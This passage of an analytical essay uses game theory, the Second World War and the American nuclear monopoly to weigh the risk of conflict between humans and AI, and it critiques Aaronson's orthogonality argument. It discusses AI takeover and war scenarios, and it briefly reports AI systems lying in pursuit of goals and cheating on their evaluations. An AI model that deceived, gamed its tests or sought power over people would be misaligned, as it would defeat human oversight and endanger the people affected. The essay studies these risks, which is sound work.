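A war might also be hard to limit once it had begun. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without restraint. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side is therefore better off holding back only if it expects the other to do so too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, help human enemies limit their wars. An AI may have no coastline and no civilians, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities. Stopping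 points have some of the same effect in wars as submission has in fights between stags, so without them a technical contest would be less likely to end early.

One limit of the model is that it treats AI systems as if they could act together as one side, though Goldstein argues that they would not need a government to do so. He also leaves out AI that is vastly stronger than people, because strategic models don't apply to such a one-sided conflict. For example, if the AI had a 0.999 chance of winning and would lose only 0.001 of the resource's value by fighting, it would accept no less than 0.998 of the resource. A deal would still be possible, but people would get almost nothing. How much the weaker side can get in a technical contest depends on how much trouble it could cause or how useful it could be.

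Goldstein proposes several ways to make war less likely. People could measure AI abilities better, limit how fast those abilities grow, and trade with AI systems so that both sides would lose more by fighting. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing in advance what retaliation each attack would bring. In Goldstein's version, each human city might be matched to a particular cluster of computers. In the four-round example, a limit on growth wouldn't have to be strict, because a peaceful deal remains possible as long as the AI's later chance of winning stays below about 0.87. But someone would have to measure that chance, and both sides would have to believe the result.

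## What the Second World War can and cannot show

The Second World War set human rivals with very different goals against each other, with all the technology they could build. Aaronson used it as evidence about AI in 2023, in the blog post explaining why AI did not terrify him. He called the war "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with almost any goal. His argument has five steps:

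1. If intelligence and good goals were unrelated, able people should have been as likely to support Hitler as to oppose him.
2. In fact, the ablest scientists and the clearest philosophers mostly sided with the Allies, while academics who became Nazis were mostly second-rate.
3. Allied scientists built weapons and broke codes that helped to win the war.
4. The Allies had these people partly because they were the more moral side.
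5. In practice, then, intelligence and good goals tend to go together.

Aaronson describes the outcome of the war as perhaps his best reason for optimism. His argument depends on historical claims about why the scientists were where they were and how much they contributed to victory, and on the assumption that a pattern among people would hold for machines.

### How the scientists came to be on the Allied side

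The Allies did have extraordinary scientists. Aaronson names fifteen, from the physicist Leo Szilard to the codebreaker Bill Tutte. Eight of them, including Richard Feynman, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, were American or British by birth and worked for their own countries. The other seven came from continental Europe: Szilard, John von Neumann, Lise Meitner, Stanislaw Ulam, Niels Bohr, Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi. Fermi's wife was Jewish, and the other six each had at least one Jewish parent.

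So the list contains no clear case of a scientist who could have worked safely for the Axis but chose the Allies on moral grounds. Fermi accepted a seat in Mussolini's Royal Academy of Italy in 1929. He left Italy in 1938, after Mussolini introduced racial laws that threatened his wife.

Germany drove out many of its own scientists. In April 1933, the new government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. The economist Fabian Waldinger found that universities dismissed about 13 to 18 percent of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians within two years, depending on the subject. Those who lost their posts were on average better researchers than those who kept them. Waldinger also found that science departments recovered from the damage Allied bombing did to their buildings, but not from the dismissals.

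Persecution can produce the pattern Aaronson noticed even if ability is unrelated to morality. Suppose a country has 1,000 scientists, of whom 100 are outstanding. Its government persecutes a minority that includes 150 of the scientists, 30 of them outstanding. All 150 flee to a rival country, and nobody else leaves. The country has lost 30 percent of its outstanding scientists but only about 13 percent of the rest. An observer counting the geniuses on each side would find that they favoured the rival, although nobody chose a side for moral reasons. One of Aaronson's readers similarly wrote that refugees from the Nazis wanted freedom or safety, which doesn't necessarily make them more moral.

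Testing Aaronson's claim would require checking whether, among the 850 scientists who were free to stay, the outstanding ones refused to work for the government more often than the others. Germany has examples on both sides. Erwin Schrödinger, who was not Jewish, gave up his chair in Berlin in 1933 because he disliked the regime. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported Hitler before he came to power and campaigned against what they called Jewish physics. Max Planck, whom Aaronson mentions as a first-rate scientist who found Nazism contemptible, stayed and led Germany's main research organisation until 1937.

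Another reader reminded Aaronson of the talented engineers who built rockets for Germany with concentration camp labour. Aaronson answered that "the good guys had better scientists who built better weapons". This was true of the atomic bomb but not of rockets, since no Allied country had anything like the V-2. The V-2's chief designer, Wernher von Braun, used his ability for whoever employed him, first Hitler and then a democracy. The United States recruited him after the war, and he later led the design of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

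Moral conviction did influence some scientists, though not always to the Allies' advantage. Meitner, whom Aaronson lists among the scientists who won the war, refused to work on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, worked on it and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

Education is also a poor guide to who opposed the regime. In January 1942, fifteen senior officials met at Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and eight of them had doctorates. Their long education didn't stop them from taking part in genocide, but this isn't evidence that education makes people worse, because German governments had long recruited officials with law degrees.

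Aaronson's fourth step is therefore right only in a limited sense. A government that persecutes people will lose some of the most capable of them, as Germany did because of its antisemitism, and a country that takes them in will benefit. But this happens because persecution makes people move, and it would happen even if intelligence had no influence on anyone's goals.

### What won the war

The scientists did help. Harry Hinsley, who worked at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years. Radar helped Britain survive the air attacks of 1940.

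The atomic bomb, the most famous product of the refugees' work, came too late to affect the war against Germany, which surrendered more than two months before the first test. Japan surrendered in August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, and historians still argue about which mattered more. By then Japan had lost most of its navy and merchant fleet.

The atomic bomb also required much more than talent. The project cost about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 people. Few countries could have afforded to spend that much in the middle of a war on a weapon that might not work, and the United States could build the factories beyond the reach of enemy bombers.

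Ordinary weapons show the same industrial advantage. The table gives the number of aircraft each country produced, to the nearest thousand.

| Country | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48,000 | 96,000 |
| Soviet Union | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Britain | 24,000 | 26,000 |
| Germany | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| Japan | 9,000 | 28,000 |

The three Allies built about four times as many aircraft as Germany and Japan in 1942, and still more than twice as many in 1944, even though German and Japanese production had grown greatly. The economic historian Mark Harrison argues that Germany and Japan had a real chance only if they won quickly. In his view, once the Allies had survived the first attacks, their larger economies and populations gave them an advantage that Germany and Japan could not overcome with better soldiers.

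A reader of Aaronson's post put this argument more bluntly, saying that the Axis powers attacked empires that controlled most of the world and lost because the smaller side usually does. The reader added that something similar had happened in the First World War, when there were no Nazis. If size explains both results, the moral difference between the sides in the second war may have had little to do with who won.

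Size doesn't explain everything. In May 1940, Germany attacked in the west with fewer tanks than its opponents and defeated France in six weeks. The historian Richard Overy argues that Allied victory was not inevitable, and that the Allies still had to learn how to turn their resources into effective forces. He also gives weight to their belief that their cause was just. This partly supports Aaronson, since the more moral side may find it easier to hold that belief. But people can believe an unjust cause is just, and many German soldiers fought on long after they had lost any realistic hope of winning.

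Phillips O'Brien, another historian of the war, emphasises air and sea power. Germany put far more of its production into aircraft and other weapons for the air and sea war than into tanks. He argues that the British and Americans won largely by destroying equipment before it could reach a battlefield, or by preventing the enemy from making it at all. His account gives technology a larger role than a count of soldiers would, but the Allies could produce this technology in huge quantities.

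The Soviet Union is the biggest problem for Aaronson's account. Most German soldiers killed in battle were fighting Soviet forces, and about 27 million Soviet citizens died. One of Aaronson's readers objected that the country that did most of this fighting was a dictatorship that repeatedly purged its intellectuals. It had also divided Poland with Germany in 1939. The same reader noted that Britain fought partly to keep its empire. The Allies were still the more moral side, but some of the credit for their victory belongs to a government that did not attract talent by being moral.

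The Soviet government even got good weapons out of scientists it persecuted. The secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed the Tu-2, one of the country's best wartime bombers, as a prisoner. Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of the Soviet space programme, worked for him in prison after time in a labour camp. Germany lost scientists through persecution partly because they were free to leave, as most Soviet scientists were not.

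### What carries over to AI

The pattern Aaronson describes depends on people choosing, or being forced to choose, where to work. Something similar could happen in AI if the best researchers prefer companies that take safety seriously, since those companies may then build the most capable systems. That would be a reason for optimism about who is in charge of AI, but it would give little reason for optimism about the goals of the systems themselves, because well-meaning developers can still train a system that pursues something they did not intend. An AI that could copy itself also would not have to attract talented supporters by behaving well.

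The orthogonality thesis is about whether making a single mind more intelligent would improve its goals. Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction, replied in a comment on Aaronson's post that all the evidence comes from humans, who share many emotions and desires and tend to reflect on themselves in similar ways. Learning and reflection may lead most people towards similar values because of what they already have in common. A very different mind could also reflect on its goals and settle on stable values, but these need not include concern for people.

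Another reader thought that even Hitler and Gandhi had most of their values in common. For example, people generally like to be respected and appreciate beauty. On this view, the two sides in the war were very close together in the range of possible minds. The differences in ability were small too. Von Neumann was much better at mathematics than an average German officer, but both needed sleep, spoke to one person at a time and learned at roughly human speed.

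Aaronson agreed with Yudkowsky that his own evidence came only from humans, and asked where else it could come from, since he was reflecting and writing, not running experiments. When another reader asked how this evidence could make him confident that AI would share human values, he said he was "not especially confident—far from it", and that the analogy only lowered his estimate of the danger.

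This is a reasonable defence of a modest conclusion. It also means that the war shouldn't count for much once better evidence is available. By 2026, researchers could observe what AI systems did when their instructions conflicted or someone threatened to replace them, which is better evidence about machines than the careers of German physicists.

In discussion with his readers, Aaronson also narrowed what he meant by good goals. He said that in his experience, kindness has no correlation with education or intelligence. He does think that both correlate with a capacity to make "morally justified decisions even in novel or unfamiliar situations". An unkind agent could know what morality requires without acting on it, so his claim has to be that this knowledge influences what the agent does.

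*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes Aaronson's passage about Nazi academics with approval. It argues that if there are moral truths, a sufficiently rational AI would discover them, much as it would discover mathematical truths, and act on them. Its author gives the orthogonality thesis only about a 50 percent chance of being true. In a comment on the essay, a reader offered a simpler explanation of why knowledge improves people. Most people already want to avoid causing suffering, and knowledge helps them notice when they cause it. A child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop stealing, while a psychopath who learns the same thing may not. If this is right, educating an AI would improve its behaviour only if it already cared about people.

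Another of Aaronson's critics argued that a link between intelligence and morality would make AI more dangerous. If clever people tend to be good, bad people have so far been at a disadvantage because they tend to be less clever. An AI that anyone can use removes this disadvantage by giving them intelligence without the morals that usually come with it. This would matter well before any AI had dangerous goals of its own. But the argument assumes that the AI will help whoever asks, and an AI that shared the moral tendencies of clever people might refuse.

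Finally, the war is a single case. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the more moral side wins 70 percent of major wars, because it attracts talent, or 50 percent, because morality makes no difference. One victory by the more moral side should raise the probability of the first view from 50 percent to about 58 percent (0.35 / 0.60), which makes it weak evidence. This calculation also assumes that nothing else explains the victory, so the Allies' larger economies make the result even less informative.

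Aaronson has since become more worried about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, he says that AI systems have already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations. He thinks governments should become more cautious, and regrets not reaching this position earlier. He remains less confident of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, and still doesn't know whether goals are independent of abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In reply to a comment, he explained the thesis that they are independent as the belief that a PhD doesn't make a person any less likely to become a Nazi. He was sceptical of strong forms of the thesis, but said that the answer was not obvious.

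### Why the war began and who won it

The war also suggests that wanting to dominate is distinct from being able to, whether or not intelligence makes anyone good. The desire to dominate helps explain why the war began, but industrial and technical capability does more to explain who won.

Hitler believed in a hierarchy of races, and meant to conquer land in eastern Europe and subject or remove the people who lived there. It is hard to imagine the war in Europe taking the form it did without these beliefs and aims. But he could not win the war just by wanting to dominate more than his enemies did. The Allies' ability to replace lost ships, aircraft and soldiers depended on their shipyards, factories and populations, and would have been much the same if Hitler had attacked for some other reason.

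The war also had causes other than a desire for conquest. Japan's leaders wanted an empire, but by 1941 they also needed oil to keep it. That year the United States, which had supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped selling it to Japan. Japan's leaders could give up their conquests in China or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and they decided to fight before their reserves ran out.

Hitler also told his commanders at a meeting in November 1937 that Germany would have to act by 1943 to 1945 at the latest, because its rivals were rearming and its relative strength would decline after that. This is an example of the shifting balance of power described in the previous section, with Germany as the side that expected to become weaker. An AI with no desire to dominate would lack one of the motives behind the Second World War, but it could still be short of something it needed or expect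 its position to get worse.

The desire to dominate also weakened Germany's war effort. It led the government to expel scientists it could have used and to murder people whose labour it needed. In parts of Ukraine, some people at first welcomed German troops as liberators from Stalin, but the brutal occupation soon lost Germany their support. A rival interested only in winning would have avoided these mistakes. So in a conflict that started for another reason, an AI without a dominance drive might be a more effective opponent than one with it.

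Surrender did not reliably protect the losers either. About three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity, many from deliberate starvation. Giving way did not protect them the way it protects a defeated stag, because the German government wanted Soviet land for its own people and had little use for prisoners. The Western Allies treated most of their prisoners far better, and after the war they helped rebuild West Germany and Japan. They had moral reasons, and they also wanted both countries as allies against the Soviet Union.

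*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical analogies for the dangers of superintelligence, uses older conquests to make a related argument. Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used somewhat better ships and cannon to force much larger countries in Africa and Asia to grant it trading rights. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force, partly by allying with peoples the Aztecs had subjected. The essay, written with extensive help from AI, concludes that a system would need only competence, not spite or ambition, to seek power.

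These examples show that a modest technical lead can produce a very unequal result. They don't show that ambition is unnecessary, since Cortés wanted gold and rank and the Portuguese wanted to control trade. The examples are also all successes. A fair test would include cases where the better-equipped side failed, such as the American war in Vietnam, and measure how often a lead of a given size was enough.

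### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, so this period is a useful case for judging whether a large technical lead results in domination.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, treats nuclear weapons as an exception among technologies. Nobody changed the balance of power for long by winning a race for electricity, cars or computers. Edison got rich, but every developed country has electricity. Even most military inventions leave rivals with something only slightly worse. When the United States developed stealth bombers, its enemies still had less stealthy bombers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country without them had no slightly worse bomb that could destroy half a city.

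Alexander writes that America's brief lead in nuclear weapons was enough to win the Second World War. This overstates the bomb's role, since Germany had already surrendered and Japan was losing. But his main point is that America's enemies soon had the bomb too. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had expected, with help from secrets Fuchs had passed on.

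During the four years when only the United States had atomic weapons, it was the most powerful country in the world but did not rule it. In 1946, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The American monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from directly challenging American troops that June, when it blocked the roads and railways to the western part of Berlin, a city deep inside Soviet-controlled territory. The Americans and British responded by flying in food and coal.

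One explanation is that the lead was smaller than it looked. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet defences. In 1949, an American military committee studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from overrunning much of western Europe. By this estimate, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, even though no other country had atomic bombs yet.

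Another explanation is that American leaders did not want to use the lead in this way. President Harry Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children. Voters who had just come through a world war had little desire for another. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government with more bombs might have faced more pressure to use them. But they have different implications for AI. If the United States was unable to dominate, the case suggests that a lead in one technology is often not enough. If it was unwilling, it was held back by scruples and political pressures that might not restrain an AI.

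Some highly intelligent people did want to use the monopoly. In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker mentioned the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to submit to a world government or face an American nuclear attack. Pinker argued that brilliance in one area doesn't carry over to every other, so a machine that thought like Russell but much faster would only reach the same bad idea sooner.

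The proposal is also a problem for Aaronson's account of the war, in which Russell is one of the clear-thinking philosophers on the Allied side. Von Neumann is another of Aaronson's examples, and one reader objected that he had advocated a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union that would have killed millions. The two men's proposals show that very intelligent people on the more moral side could recommend mass killing if they thought it would prevent something worse, though they don't prove that intelligence is unrelated to good goals.

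Russell's reasoning is close to the instrumental argument about AI. He wanted lasting peace, and he became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament in the 1950s. He expected that a world with two nuclear powers would probably end in nuclear war, and saw that one power could prevent this only while it still had a monopoly. This reasoning took him from a final goal that most people share to a plan for one country to coerce the rest of the world. We can explain his plan without supposing that he enjoyed the thought of outranking the Russians.

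His forecast was wrong, at least so far. The Soviet Union got the bomb, and the two countries avoided nuclear war for the rest of the century. Their leaders came to understand that neither side could win one, though they also had some luck, particularly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An AI that reasoned as Russell did could make the same kind of mistake, and if it had the means, it might act before anyone could find out that it was wrong.

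Alexander expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber more than the atomic bomb. A country two years behind would still have AI, though slightly worse, and could steal or copy what it lacked. He allows for one exception, an AI that passes a threshold and then improves itself so fast that a lead of months becomes a lead of centuries. He is sceptical of this because computing power often limits progress, but says that if it happened, nobody would have time to check whether the AI still did what its makers wanted.

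We can't tell from the nuclear monopoly how likely that exception is. The American lead in 1945 did not speed up American physics in 1946, because a bomb could not design the next bomb. AI systems already help to develop their successors, so a lead in AI could grow instead of shrinking. But the Soviet Union needed four years, a vast industrial effort and the help of several spies to build its first bomb, while someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough computers to run it.
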